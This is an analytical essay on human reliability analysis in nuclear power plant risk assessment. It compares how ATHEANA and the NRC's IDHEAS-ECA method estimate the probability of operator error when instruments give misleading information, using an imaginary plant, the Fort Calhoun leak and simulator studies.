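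The team can add its result to the PRA by attaching 0.0245 to the existing human failure event, or by splitting the event tree so that each context has its own branch. Splitting is safer when the same context affects more than one action. Suppose a second action, such as closing the backup valve, has the same error probabilities as the first. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.0006 for the chance that the crew fails at both. Calculating the chance separately for each context and then combining the results gives about 0.0046, more than seven times as much, because a crew misled by the valve light is likely to get both actions wrong.

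### The Fort Calhoun critique

The most detailed challenge to ATHEANA's numbers is Dougherty's *Human errors of commission revisited*, a technical note accepted by a journal in April 1997. Dougherty tested the small-leak example in the 1996 report by Cooper and colleagues against a real leak at the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska.

On the night of 3 July 1992 an electrical fault shut down the reactor there. Pressure rose, and a safety valve on the pressurizer opened but did not fully close. The pressure gauge on the front panel read too high, which made the margin below boiling look adequate. Two other gauges were on a back panel, out of the crew's sight. The operators followed their procedure and stopped two of the three injection pumps. The shift technical advisor, who did not usually work with this crew, eventually found that the gauges disagreed, but the senior operator trusted the colleague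 at the panel. The error had negligible consequences.

In the 1996 example, false readings of pressure and pressurizer level lead a crew to stop injection during a small leak and never restore it. The report put the probability of operator failure at 0.15 and the frequency of the whole sequence at 1.5 in 100,000 per year. Dougherty remarks that a figure this high would dominate most plants' risk assessments. He accepts that a crew might wrongly stop the pumps, but finds it incredible that the error would last for hours. At Fort Calhoun, signs of a leak appeared in the containment within 19 minutes. Since Three Mile Island, plants have also had procedures that require crews to check the vital safety functions whatever their diagnosis, and a technical support centre whose staff join the response within about an hour.

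His own estimate starts from 0.032 for misinterpreting the symptoms. He multiplies this by 6 for the early hours of the morning, which gives 0.19. He then multiplies by 0.5 for the chance that the technical advisor fails to correct the crew, and by 0.14 for the chance that the support centre also fails to, which gives about 0.013. Two more factors of 0.14 for later warning signs reduce it to 0.00025, which is 600 times lower than the ATHEANA figure. The sequence frequency falls to 2.5 in 100 million per year.

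The two sides roughly agree about the initial error, at 0.19 and 0.15. Almost all of the difference between their results comes from recovery, and Dougherty's recovery factors are also judgments. If the two later warnings each had a 50% chance of failing to change anyone's mind, his result would be about 0.0034, or 13 times higher. Fort Calhoun doesn't settle the disagreement because the crew left one pump running, so we don't know how long they would have kept all three off. Still, the critique identified a real weakness in the example, which gave no credit for the safeguards that plants had added since 1979.

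### The peer review of 1998

In June 1998 four outside specialists met in Seattle to review a draft of the full ATHEANA method. They were favourable overall and praised the search for unsafe actions and error-forcing contexts. One reviewer knew of no other published approach that covered errors of commission so extensively. Forester, Ramey-Smith and colleagues, who developed the method, reproduce and answer the criticisms in *Discussion of Comments from a Peer Review*.

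One criticism was that the quantification was weak and the results of the trial application were "unsubstantiated". The quantification depended so heavily on expert judgment that different analysts might get different answers. The developers agreed that users needed more guidance to get consistent results. They defended using HEART in the trial, saying its task conditions came closest to the contexts they had identified. They were open to other methods of structured expert judgment, but pointed out that someone must then choose the reference values between which the experts place their estimates, and that this choice is hard to justify.

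ATHEANA's developers rejected a proposal for tables showing how much each human factor raises the error probability. They believed that the factors mislead the crew in combination and that the effect can't be divided among them. This position is coherent, but it gives up the most obvious way to make two analysts' estimates agree. They also conceded that their treatment of recovery was problematic and needed more work.

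The reviewers also doubted that utilities would pay for such a large effort. The developers accepted that applying the method carefully would take significant resources, and said it was not yet clear whether the method would find many events that greatly raised the calculated risk.

### The advisory committee's letter

In a 1999 letter titled *NUREG-1624, Revision 1* after the draft it reviewed, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards judged that the qualitative part of ATHEANA was at an advanced stage and achieving its purpose, but that the quantitative part "still needs significant development". The guidance on probabilities was very general. HEART predated ATHEANA by several years, and nobody had adapted it to the new method. The advice on expert judgment made no use of the large body of work on how to elicit it. The committee also thought that analysts could estimate the likelihood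 of plant conditions, but that the probabilities of human factors were much harder to evaluate.

George Apostolakis, who chaired the subcommittee on human factors, had been blunter at its meeting that November. The transcript is in the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Human Factors* (1999). He called the quantification chapter a disappointment after the "beautiful stuff" before it, and complained that after all the work of finding a context, the analyst is told to find a method. Dana Powers, another member, asked how he would recognise that ATHEANA was more realistic than older methods. Mark Cunningham of the NRC staff answered that one clue would be how well it could reproduce real accidents. Reproducing accidents is a fair test of whether the method describes errors correctly, but it does little to test the probabilities.

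The committee also objected to the term "error-forcing context". The draft defined it as a situation in which human error is likely, but also allowed for contexts so weak that error was no more likely than usual. Dougherty had already argued that if a situation truly forces an action, the crew has no chance of success and "error" is the wrong word. The NRC kept the term, and the final version of 2000 still contains the passage about weak contexts.

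### What the 2007 guide changed

The elicitation procedure most directly addresses the committee's complaint about expert judgment. It draws on the guidance for seismic hazard studies that the committee had recommended, and it adds explicit uncertainty distributions. The NRC also responded to the concern about cost by advising analysts on when to use the method. They can leave out human failure events whose estimated probability is already above about 0.3, since a harder context could not raise it much, and concentrate on those that most influence the plant's risk.

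The guide lets analysts drop a deviation scenario if the crew would very probably recover from the error, but warns against optimism about crews that have settled on a wrong explanation. This advice covers both sides of the Fort Calhoun dispute but does not specify how large the recovery factor should be.

A handful of people still judge what share of crews would err in a given context, and another panel could reach a different figure. Forester and colleagues wrote in their reply to the 1998 reviewers that the lack of data on crews in real nuclear accidents limits the precision of any method. At the imaginary plant, a share of 10 percent would give a total of 0.0145, and a share of 60 percent would give 0.0395.

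## Calculating the effect of misleading information in IDHEAS-ECA

An ATHEANA team gets its error probability from experts who discuss one context at length. An analyst using IDHEAS-ECA divides the human action into mental steps, notes the features of the situation that make each step harder, and looks up a number for each feature in published tables. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, which replaced the first version in 2022, describes the procedure in eight steps. The first four establish what happens and where people could fail, the next three calculate the probability, and the last covers uncertainty and documentation. The NRC intends the method mainly for its own staff, who assess real events, inspection findings and utilities' requests to change their licences.

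### From the human failure event to the influencing factors

The analyst first writes the accident as a story with a timeline, following what the operators see and believe at each point. One of the NRC's prompts is to ask what information could mislead the operators into a wrong diagnosis. The analyst then defines the human failure event by stating what counts as success, which cue should start the action, when the action is complete and how much time the crew has.

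Next, the analyst identifies the critical tasks within the action, which are those that must succeed to avoid the human failure event. The NRC advises analysts to begin by treating the whole action as one critical task and to split it only where conditions differ between parts. Splitting an action into many small pieces makes the context harder to see and requires the analyst to estimate a probability for each piece.

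A critical task needs between one and five mental functions:

- detection: noticing cues or gathering information
- understanding: combining the information with a mental model to make sense of the situation
- decisionmaking: choosing a strategy, making a plan or judging between options
- action execution: carrying out the decision on the equipment
- interteam coordination: working with a separate team, such as operators out in the plant

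A cognitive failure mode is the failure of one of these functions. The functions occur in sequence, and each failure mode applies only if the earlier functions succeeded. In a failure of understanding, the crew reads the displays correctly but misunderstands the state of the plant. In a failure of decisionmaking, the crew understands the plant's state but makes a bad decision.

The analyst describes the context with 20 performance-influencing factors, which cover the surroundings, the plant's systems, the people and the task. Each factor has a list of attributes, which are specific ways it can make errors more likely, such as a control-room indicator that is hard to pick out from a crowded background. Good conditions can only cancel attributes. For example, if a crew has practised a rare accident, the analyst does not mark the scenario as unfamiliar.

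Three of the factors are base factors: the availability and reliability of information, the familiarity of the scenario, and the complexity of the task. They supply a starting error probability for each cognitive failure mode, which the other 17 factors multiply.

### The equations

The human error probability, P, combines two ways of failing. Pc is the probability that the crew makes an error even though it has enough time. Pt is the probability that the action takes longer than the time available. The crew succeeds only if it avoids both, so the analyst multiplies the two chances of success and subtracts the product from one:

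P = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt)

To find Pt, the analyst estimates ranges for the time the crew needs and the time it has, then calculates how often the crew would need more time than it has. In one NRC example, crews typically need 20 minutes and have 30. Pt is then about 0.003, or 0.025 if the analyst assumes a different distribution for the available time.

The analyst works out Pc in the same way from the critical tasks (CT), and each critical task from its cognitive failure modes (CFM):

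Pc = 1 − (1 − P(CT₁)) × (1 − P(CT₂)) × …

P(CT) = 1 − (1 − P(CFM₁)) × (1 − P(CFM₂)) × …

The probability of each failure mode starts from a base value, which combines the values for information (INF), scenario familiarity (SF) and task complexity (TC):

P(base) = 1 − (1 − P(INF)) × (1 − P(SF)) × (1 − P(TC))

If nothing in these three factors applies, the analyst uses the lowest value the NRC allows. This is 0.0001 for detection and action execution, and 0.001 for the other three failure modes. The remaining attributes then enter as weights, w, and the analyst divides the result by a recovery factor, Re:

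P(CFM) = P(base) × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] ÷ Re

A weight is the error rate with the attribute present divided by the rate without it. For example, scattering related readings around the control room has a weight of 2 for understanding, so it doubles the probability that the crew misunderstands the situation. With a second attribute of weight 2, the probability would be three times the original, because the formula adds the increases instead of multiplying the weights.

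### The values for unreliable information

Misleading indications enter through the information factor, for which the NRC gives four levels of unreliability.

| State of the information | Base error probability |
|---|---|
| The crew knows that a source could be temporarily unreliable, or readings go out of date before the crew uses them | 0.01 |
| A source could be unreliable and the crew will probably recognise this, or key pieces of information conflict | 0.05 |
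| Key information is highly uncertain | 0.1 |
| Key information is misleading or inaccurate | 0.3 |

These values apply only to understanding and decisionmaking. The NRC marks the factor as not applicable to detection. This fits the definitions, because operators who correctly read a false light have detected what the panel displayed, and their error is in believing it.

Missing information has separate values, the highest of which is 0.2, for a key indication that is absent or masked, like the reactor water level at Three Mile Island. IDHEAS-ECA thus treats a misleading reading as one and a half times as dangerous as a missing one. This ordering is plausible because a crew can at least know that a reading is missing.

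The NRC derived most of the numbers in its tables from a database of human error studies and filled the gaps by interpolation and judgment. The software lets analysts choose values between the listed levels.

The choice of level depends heavily on what the analyst thinks the crew knows. The warning in the shift briefing could have led an analyst to choose 0.01 or 0.05 for Crystal River 3, but the crew still believed the faulty indicator. One event cannot show that those values are too low, but it shows that a warning at the start of a shift may not help the crew during an emergency.

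### The pressurizer leak

For the stuck relief valve at the imaginary plant, the human failure event is again that operators leave the reactor with too little injection. One critical task is enough to analyze this event: keeping the injection pumps running until the reactor no longer needs them.

The analyst leaves out action execution because this task requires no work on the equipment, and interteam coordination because the control-room crew counts as a single team. Detection is easy, since everyone can see the valve light and the rising level, so the analyst gives it the lowest value, 0.0001. The analyst still has to assess understanding and decisionmaking.

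For understanding, the analyst selects misleading key information, with a value of 0.3, because of the false valve light and the accurate but deceptive pressurizer level. The crews have also practised only leaks in which the level falls. This matches an attribute of scenario familiarity, a mismatched mental model, which has a value of 0.026. Combining the two gives

1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.026) = 0.318

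The crews' training hardly changes the result, although in the ATHEANA analysis it was a large part of why the rising level would fool them. The 0.3 arguably already includes the effect of training, since an accurate reading can mislead only people who expect something else. If so, the analyst should leave out the 0.026.

The table also lists 0.3 for decisionmaking. An analyst who applies it there as well, and leaves out the mental model, gets

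1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.51

Including the mental model under understanding, which contributes the second 0.3, raises the estimate from about a third of crews to about half (0.523).

### Whether to count the misleading reading twice

The definition of the decisionmaking failure mode is the main argument against the second count. Writing the formula for the two functions in a different form makes this clearer:

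P = P(understanding fails) + P(understanding succeeds) × P(decisionmaking fails, given that understanding succeeded)

The last term covers only crews that have worked out that the reactor is losing water through the relief valve. Those crews know why the level is high and that the valve light is wrong, so the same two readings can't mislead them again. Including a second 0.3 for these readings therefore counts one hazard twice. The NRC warns analysts against selecting several attributes for the same difficulty.

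The 0.3 can be right for decisionmaking if a different reading misleads the crew at that point. At Fort Calhoun, for example, a pressure gauge made the margin below boiling look adequate. The procedure allows a crew to stop pumps when that margin is large enough, so a crew that knew it had a leak could still stop them because of such a gauge. An analyst should therefore name the reading that misleads the crew's decision before using the value.

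Even if the crew at the imaginary plant recognised the leak, it would face a conflict, because its informal rule is never to let the pressurizer fill and injection is filling it. The NRC lists competing goals, where pursuing one goal blocks another, as an attribute of task complexity and gives it a value of 0.14 for decisionmaking. The table shows how the three choices affect the result, with understanding at 0.318 throughout.

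| What the analyst selects for decisionmaking | Decisionmaking | Whole action |
|---|---|---|
| No attribute, so the lowest value | 0.001 | 0.319 |
| Competing goals | 0.14 | 0.414 |
| Misleading information again | 0.3 | 0.523 |

Competing goals is easier to defend than misleading information, although 14 percent seems high for crews that know the reactor is short of water. The lowest value would suit crews whose training led them to prioritize injection.

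### Weights on top of a high base value

None of these totals accounts for the crew having to go to the back panel to read the margin below boiling. The weight of 2 for scattered readings fits this situation. It would double the probability of misunderstanding from 0.318 to 0.636, a bigger change than any of the choices about decisionmaking makes.

An analyst could easily miss this because the NRC's worksheet offers ready-made wording for several factors when the action takes place in the main control room. For the interface, the worksheet's wording is that the factor has no impact because the control room's design meets regulatory requirements. The back panel at the imaginary plant may meet those requirements, but the operator still has to leave the main controls to use it.

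Another problem is that larger weights can produce a probability above 1. If the crews have not learned to look for confirmation before dismissing a critical reading, such as the high temperature in the discharge pipe, the weight for understanding is 10 and the formula gives 3.18. A weight of 10 makes sense for a task that people get wrong one time in a hundred, but people already get this one wrong a third of the time.

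The same happens with the attribute most relevant to this subject, procedures that don't tell operators to seek confirming data when the data may mislead them. Its weight is 30 for both understanding and decisionmaking, and multiplying that by the 0.3 for misleading information gives 9. The weight gives a usable figure only at the mildest level of unreliability, where 30 times 0.01 is 0.3. Because the formula as written has no upper limit, the tables don't determine the answer when an analyst combines such attributes. The analyst has to treat the error as certain or decide that the attributes overlap.

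### The recovery factor

Dividing by the recovery factor gives credit for the chance that the crew corrects its error in time. The factor is 1 by default, which gives no credit, and can be set to any larger number. It applies separately to each cognitive failure mode, because a crew may notice a slip of the hand sooner than a wrong diagnosis.

The NRC allows credit for correcting a failure only if the crew can still go back and do the task correctly. Cues that reveal the failure must also be available early enough to leave time for the correction, and someone on the crew must be responsible for watching for them.

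The NRC wants analysts to give credit for correcting an error only when there is a specific mechanism, such as a later procedure step that makes the crew check its earlier work, a status check at shift turnover or a new alarm. The base values already account for ordinary vigilance because they come from data on people who checked their own work or had a colleague check it. The credit must also be smaller if the correction depends on the same conditions that caused the error.

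At the imaginary plant, the leak probably meets the four conditions. The crew can turn the pumps back up, and the ATHEANA team has already listed several cues. But a misled crew could explain those cues away, which is a reason to use a small factor.

The NRC gives no reference values for recovery because recovery varies so much between situations and because its staff had not studied the topic thoroughly. In SPAR-H, an earlier NRC method, analysts divide the error probability by 10 if the crew has extra time and by 100 if it has a great deal. The IDHEAS At-Power method, which covers control-room crews responding to accidents at full power, has factors from 2 to 20. The NRC considered it premature to adopt such numbers for IDHEAS-ECA because the method has such a wide range of uses. In 2022 it was planning separate guidance on recovery.

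This gap matters more than the choice of value for decisionmaking. Dividing the 0.318 for understanding by 2 gives 0.16, and dividing it by 20 gives 0.016. Dougherty's recovery estimates in his critique of the 1996 ATHEANA example are equivalent to dividing by more than 700. IDHEAS-ECA, including its published tables, therefore does not help settle the question on which he and ATHEANA's developers differed most.

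### Misleading data in the At-Power method

IDHEAS At-Power treats misleading data as a type of failure rather than a feature of the situation. Xing, Parry and colleagues (2017) developed the method in *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)* for accidents that begin inside the plant while the reactor is running. The NRC produced it jointly with the Electric Power Research Institute, the US power industry's research organisation. It models control-room crews that have trained together and have fixed roles.

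Instead of the five cognitive failure modes, Xing and colleagues use more specific crew failure modes, each with its own decision tree. The analyst answers a series of questions about the conditions to reach a probability that a panel of experts has already estimated. One of the trees is for "Data Misleading or Not Available".

The false valve light fits this tree, but other parts of the same accident fit different ones. A crew that attributes the hot discharge pipe to the valve's first opening has dismissed critical data, which has a separate tree. Another tree covers stopping the search for data too early, as a crew does when it settles on the idea that the reactor is too full. IDHEAS-ECA puts all of this under failure of understanding and represents poor preparation for the last two errors with weights of 10 and 15.

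The finer categories require the analyst to specify exactly what went wrong. They also create another way to double count, because the analyst has to decide whether a crew's single wrong idea about the plant counts as one type of failure or three.

Experts estimated the At-Power probabilities with trained control-room crews in mind, so the estimates suit the imaginary plant well. But Xing and colleagues model errors in responses that the plant requires. To apply the method to throttling the pumps, an analyst would have to describe the throttling as a failure to keep injection running. The estimates would also be a poor guide to work outside the control room, which was one of the reasons for developing IDHEAS-ECA.

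### How the method differs from ATHEANA

An IDHEAS-ECA analyst scores a context that someone has already identified. If nobody had thought of a leak at the top of the pressurizer, the analyst would have scored an ordinary pipe break, with reliable information and a familiar scenario. With no attributes selected, the error probability would have been about 0.002.

The NRC does tell analysts to check whether departures from the modelled accident would seriously affect the crew, and to add new human failure events if so. It also tells them to look for errors of commission that operators would have a well-intentioned reason to make, such as competing goals. But this guidance is about a page long, and for errors of commission it summarises fuller accounts, including the one in the 2000 version of ATHEANA. It has no equivalent of ATHEANA's four searches. Analysts can combine the two methods by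 using ATHEANA to find the scenario and IDHEAS-ECA to calculate the probability of human error.

Unlike ATHEANA's experts, who judge the conditions together, an IDHEAS-ECA analyst scores each attribute separately and lets the formula combine them. The formula reproduces some of the interaction that ATHEANA's developers cared about, because the weights multiply the base value. The back panel therefore adds 0.318 to the probability of misunderstanding when the readings mislead, but only 0.001 in an ordinary leak. However, the formula adds the weights together, which the NRC acknowledges may not always give a good estimate when factors interact. The NRC lists this problem as future work.

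An advantage of IDHEAS-ECA is that an outsider can trace every number to an entry in a table and dispute the analyst's choice of entry. Two analysts may still disagree. According to the NRC, benchmark studies of human reliability methods have found that differences in the qualitative analysis are an important reason why results differ. In 2019 the NRC held a workshop at which six analysts used the IDHEAS-ECA software, but they skipped the qualitative steps and went straight to selecting attributes. It says that the exercise neither verified nor validated the method.

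Finally, IDHEAS-ECA has no term for how often a context arises. The analyst has to attach the probability to the right share of accidents. Using 0.319 for the 5 percent of small leaks that come from the stuck valve, and 0.002 for the rest, gives

0.05 × 0.319 + 0.95 × 0.002 = 0.018

The stuck valve accounts for almost 90 percent of this total. The ATHEANA calculation gave a similar result, 0.0245, but the similarity means little because the experts' figures in that example were invented and already included recovery.

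The 0.002 for ordinary leaks is open to question because it depends on classing a small leak as a well-practised, routine scenario. Crews do practise small leaks but almost never face a real one, and the NRC has another attribute for scenarios that crews have trained on but rarely perform. Selecting that attribute raises the probability for an ordinary leak to about 0.02 and roughly doubles the total.

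## What the error probability for misleading information rests on

In the IDHEAS-ECA estimate for the stuck relief valve, almost the whole result came from one table entry, the 0.3 for misleading key information. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, describes the human error data behind the method's values in a draft that covers data up to June 2020. According to the NRC's *Research Information Letters* list for 2025, the final version came out in January 2025 and a verification of it in July, so some entries may have changed. But the staff combined the data for IDHEAS-ECA in 2019, so the draft is a good guide to the data they had.

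### The studies behind the value

The collection has 27 tables, and most of their rows give a task, the conditions and an error rate. The staff ranked the sources by how directly they apply to reactor crews. Nuclear operating and simulator data come first, followed by data on professionals in other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgment. The rows for misleading or unreliably displayed information include every type except laboratory experiments.

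| People and task | Faulty information | Error rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operators diagnosing faults in simulator training | Misleading information recorded in the scenario | 4.9% (3 of 61) | 1.0% (25 of 2,552) without it |
| Control-room crews, as judged by experts | Main source wrong, but not obviously | 32% | 1.2% if obviously wrong |
| Control-room crews, as judged by experts | Unreliable indications, and the crew has formed a wrong expectation | 25% | 0.33% without the wrong expectation |
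| Physicians making decisions about drugs | Inaccurate or misleading information | 37% | None given |
| Pilots in icing conditions, aircraft about to stall | Partly wrong status display | 73.6% | 7.9% with a correct display |
| Pilots in icing conditions, aircraft stalled | Partly wrong information | 89% | 18% with correct information |
| Pilots in icing conditions, aircraft stalled | Partly wrong information, pilots unaware of this | 64% | 36% if told about it |

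The expert estimates come from a panel of six that the NRC and the industry assembled for IDHEAS At-Power. The panel put the probability that a crew fails to consult another source when its main one is wrong at 32 percent, which is 27 times its figure for a source that is obviously wrong. These estimates depend most on whether the crew has a reason to doubt the reading.

The pilots' error rates are the highest in the table. In a study by Sarter and others, pilots dealt with ice on a simulated aircraft under time pressure. Some had an extra display of the aircraft's icing status, which was partly wrong in one condition. Pilots with the wrong information did much worse than those without timely information, who stalled 30 percent of the time. In slides that present the same stall rates, the NRC calls the source of the wrong information a decision aid. The evidence behind a value that analysts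 apply to faulty instruments therefore already includes a faulty aid.

The draft describes the pilots' information as 30 percent inaccurate. If this means that the aid was wrong on 30 percent of the runs, the 89 percent stall rate must refer to those runs alone. Otherwise, pilots would have stalled on at least 84 percent of the runs with correct information, compared with 18 percent in the condition where the information was always correct. Which runs the figure covers matters to anyone who wants to use it for a diagnosis aid, because they need the probability that operators act on a recommendation given that it is wrong.

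None of the other rows clearly involves a decision aid. The expert estimates concern plant indications, and the operators in training were presumably reading plant instruments too. The entry for the physicians does not give the source of the misleading information.

### From error rates to a single value

Xing and Chang (2018) acknowledged in *Use of IDHEAS General Methodology to Incorporate Human Performance Data* that there was too little data to calculate error probabilities for every combination of conditions. They proposed estimating the probabilities from the available data and general knowledge. A year later, the NRC staff made the estimates by hand because a statistical fit with so little data and so many unknowns would have been unstable.

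The IDHEAS developers started with studies that isolated one mental function and one bad condition. Where a task needed both understanding and decisionmaking, they halved the error rate unless the study gave a reason not to. Where people were also short of time, they subtracted an estimate of the errors that time pressure alone would have caused. Where good nuclear data existed, they based the value on those data and used other studies to adjust it. They then compared the results with expert estimates and with reported rates of human error in real events.

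The draft demonstrates this procedure on the lowest error probability for detection. Applying the same rules to the pilots who came close to stalling gives a result near 0.3. The error rate with correct information was 0.079, and the lowest value for understanding or decisionmaking is 0.001, so

errors from time pressure ≈ 0.079 − 0.001 = 0.078

errors from misleading information ≈ 0.736 − 0.078 = 0.658

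errors for each function ≈ 0.658 ÷ 2 = 0.33

The same calculation for the pilots who stalled gives 0.36. The physicians' 0.37 and the experts' 0.32 need no adjustment for a second function. The staff may have weighed the studies differently, but 0.3 is a reasonable round number for these four results.

The calculation subtracts and halves probabilities, which is a reasonable approximation only when they are small. If an analyst enters 0.33 for both functions, the IDHEAS-ECA formula gives a combined probability of 0.55, well below the 0.658 it should reproduce. Working backwards through the formula instead gives 0.46 for each function in the first case and 0.63 in the second.

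The halving also affects whether analysts should enter the 0.3 twice. The objection to entering it twice was that a crew that has understood the situation is no longer misled by the same reading. If that is true of the pilots, nearly all their errors were failures of understanding, and the value for understanding alone should be around 0.7. An analyst who enters 0.3 only once then predicts less than half of the pilots' error rate. The experts' 0.32 already refers to understanding alone, so it supports entering 0.3 once. The choice between one entry and two depends partly on which of these sources the analyst trusts more.

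Reactor operators in training failed in 3 of 61 attempts. This is the only nuclear performance data in the table for misleading information, and by the staff's own ranking it should have come first. Yet its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 14 percent, which excludes 0.3. The draft lists the result under several degrees of unreliability, including the mild one in which crews probably recognise the problem. The staff probably used the training data for that level, since IDHEAS-ECA assigns it 0.05.

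The training data also conflict with the method's ranking of misleading information as more dangerous than missing information. Operators failed 8 of 31 diagnoses (26 percent) when information was missing, compared with 4.9 percent when it was misleading. Either set of scenarios may have included other difficulties, so the data do not disprove the ranking, but they do not support it.

Xing and colleagues warn that nobody had independently verified the entries, and advise analysts to check them before use. Some errors are easy to find. One row gives an error rate of 0.46 for five of nine physicians, but five of nine is 0.56. The text swaps the experts' figures for obvious and hidden faults, although the table has them in the sensible order. The same expert estimate, 25 percent for crews with a wrong expectation, seems to appear as evidence for two factors, unreliable information and unfamiliar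 scenarios. An analyst who selects both factors may be counting the same judgment twice.

The collection also does not cover errors of commission as a topic, because Xing and colleagues considered that area underdeveloped. The error rates for misunderstanding may still apply when a misunderstanding leads to a wrong action. But the data do not separate crews that failed to act from crews that took a harmful action, as the crew at Three Mile Island did.

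### Crews facing masked or false readings

Better evidence on difficult situations comes from the International HRA Empirical Study and the US HRA Empirical Study, in which licensed crews responded to accidents in simulators. The international study compared what human reliability methods predicted with what the crews did. Xing and colleagues report three cases from these studies in which important information was masked or false.

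| Accident | What the crews could not readily see | Crews that failed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of feedwater, international study | Two steam generators were emptier than their gauges showed | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |
| Steam generator tube rupture, international study | A tube leak hidden by the rupture | 9 of 10 | 55–100% |
| Loss of coolant, US study | A small leak hidden by a large one | 4 of 5 | 28–99% |

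The loss-of-feedwater case is the closest to a misleading indication. As in the NRC's example for the ATHEANA formula, the crews had lost all feedwater and had to cool the core directly with injected water. The procedure called for them to start when the level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12 percent. But two of the gauges stuck at 16 and 14 percent while the real level kept falling towards zero, so the criterion, taken literally, would never be met. To act in time, a crew had to work out that the gauges were wrong.

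A second problem kept the crews busy. One condensate pump was still running, so the crews lowered the pressure in the steam generators to let it supply water. But the pump was degraded, and its pressure was so low that the generators dried out before it could deliver enough water. Seven of the ten crews failed to start the direct cooling before the generators were dry. This measure does not show how many of them would have started it later.

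The draft classifies these cases as missing or masked information, for which IDHEAS-ECA gives a value of 0.2. That fits the two hidden leaks. But the stuck gauges gave a plausible false reading when the procedure depended on them, so 0.3 would be the more natural choice. An analyst who selected only that value would have expected about three of the ten crews to fail. Adding the unfamiliar scenario and the pump distraction would bring the estimate closer to seven, but the right attributes are much easier to choose after seeing the result.

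The case is a poor test of the 0.3 anyway, because the false gauges and the misleading pump acted together and nobody ran the same accident with only one of them. The results were also part of the data available to the NRC staff when they set the method's values, so a method that matched them would only have reproduced some of its inputs.

Xing and Chang note that such comparisons have also found differences between analysts using the same method. Even with a perfect error probability for misleading information, two analysts would get different answers if one recognised the stuck gauges as misleading and the other treated them as a minor equipment fault.

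The error rate is 5 percent in the training data and 70 to 90 percent in these experiments, probably because the scenarios were chosen differently. Training exercises are mostly accidents that crews are expected to handle, and a false reading may be a small complication that another gauge exposes. The benchmark studies included accidents with serious complications. Neither set is a random sample of the misleading situations that could arise in a plant. An ATHEANA team that has searched for the worst plausible combination of plant conditions should expect an error rate closer to that in the experiments.

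### The review of the formula

The value of 0.3 also depends on how the method combines it with other factors. The NRC commissioned the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory, to review the formula. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023) compares the formula with earlier methods and reports interviews with eight people who had developed or studied them.

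Baweja and colleagues first examined the separation between the three base factors and the 17 that multiply the result. Most older methods start instead from a standard error rate for the type of task and multiply it when conditions are bad. The reviewers found no comparable separation in any of the methods they discussed with the developers. The developers agreed that some factors matter more than others, but had not treated the more important ones as a different kind of quantity. The reviewers concluded that their findings neither supported the separation nor ruled it out.

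They also examined whether the effects of several factors should be added or multiplied. Older methods mostly multiply them, which the developers described as largely convention. The few papers that had studied the question seemed to favour adding, as IDHEAS-ECA does for its weights. Yet most of the developers believed the factors influence one another, which could be a reason to multiply. The reviewers recommended experiments that vary three factors at a time.

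With a starting probability of 0.3, two further attributes with weights of 2 give 0.9 if their effects add and an impossible 1.2 if they multiply. The review did not test either version against the number of errors people make, so it does not show which is more accurate. An analyst who combines several attributes with misleading information is therefore relying on a formula with little evidence behind it, as well as on the uncertain 0.3.

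### The Bayesian study of uncertainty

Analysts using IDHEAS-ECA are supposed to consider uncertainty, but most of the guidance on it covers the time available rather than the probability of mental error. Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, tried to estimate the uncertainty in that probability. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of possible values for each unknown and narrows the range as data come in.

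Their model is a small version of the IDHEAS-ECA formula, with two base factors that each have three levels of severity and two weights that each have five. Before seeing any data, they allowed every base probability to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, as long as a worse level had a higher value, and the weights to lie between 1 and 5. They then fitted the model to 21 rows of synthetic data, generated to resemble the structure and quantity of the NRC's collection. Each row gave the number of errors and trials under stated conditions.

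For three example tasks, the 95th percentile of the error probability was 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th percentile. Radziszewski and Sakurahara consider this uncertainty comparable to that in other PRA inputs. Where a condition had fewer than three rows of data, the ratio could reach 5 to 10. They present the results as preliminary and are applying the approach to the real data and the full formula.

The lower range is weak evidence about misleading information, because all three example tasks use the mildest level of both base factors. In IDHEAS-ECA terms, these tasks have good information, and other factors make two of them harder. The most severe levels had only one or two rows of data each, and their estimated probabilities remained spread over a wide range. Misleading information is a severe level of a base factor, so the ratio of 5 to 10 is more relevant, although it too comes from invented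 data.

Even that ratio covers only part of the uncertainty. The model assumes that pilots, physicians and reactor operators all err at the same rate under the same conditions, but the collected data have no such common rate. Misleading information led to errors in 4.9 percent of diagnoses in reactor training and in 89 percent of the simulated flights, and more trials would not remove that difference. The limit of 5 on the weights is also too low for IDHEAS-ECA, where some weights are as high as 30.

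### How wide the range around 0.3 is

If 0.3 is the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, a ratio of 5 between the percentiles gives 0.13 to 0.67, and a ratio of 10 gives 0.09 to 0.95. The direct evidence covers a slightly wider range, from 0.05 in operator training to about 0.9 in the flight simulator and in one of the control-room experiments. An analyst who knows only that key information is misleading could therefore reasonably use a range of 0.05 to 0.9. This range is a judgment based on a few dissimilar studies, not a confidence interval.

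Much of the width comes from putting very different situations into one category. Xing and Chang point out that information reliability is among the factors that affect error probabilities most, and that it should ideally vary on a continuous scale. In one experiment in the NRC's collection, students chose between two or four options while the researchers reduced the consistency of the information from 100 to 10 percent. The students' error rate rose smoothly from almost zero to 40 percent with two options and 60 percent with four, close to the 50 and 75 percent that guessing would produce. A misleading source can lead to more errors than guessing, as the pilots' results suggest, because it pushes people towards one particular wrong answer.

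An analyst can narrow the range by describing the situation more precisely. Values near the bottom suit a reading that another gauge clearly contradicts, when the crew has time to compare the two. Values of 0.7 or more suit a false reading that matches what the crew expects and satisfies a step in the procedure, as the stuck gauges did in the loss-of-feedwater experiment. The stuck relief valve is closer to the second case, although the hot discharge pipe and the margin below boiling give the crew some chance of recognizing that the indication is misleading.

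The earlier IDHEAS-ECA calculation for all small leaks at the imaginary plant gave 0.018. The total is 0.0044 if the error probability for the stuck valve is 0.05, and 0.047, more than ten times as high, if it is 0.9. The analyst would need to use the whole range in the PRA before comparing this human failure event with others.

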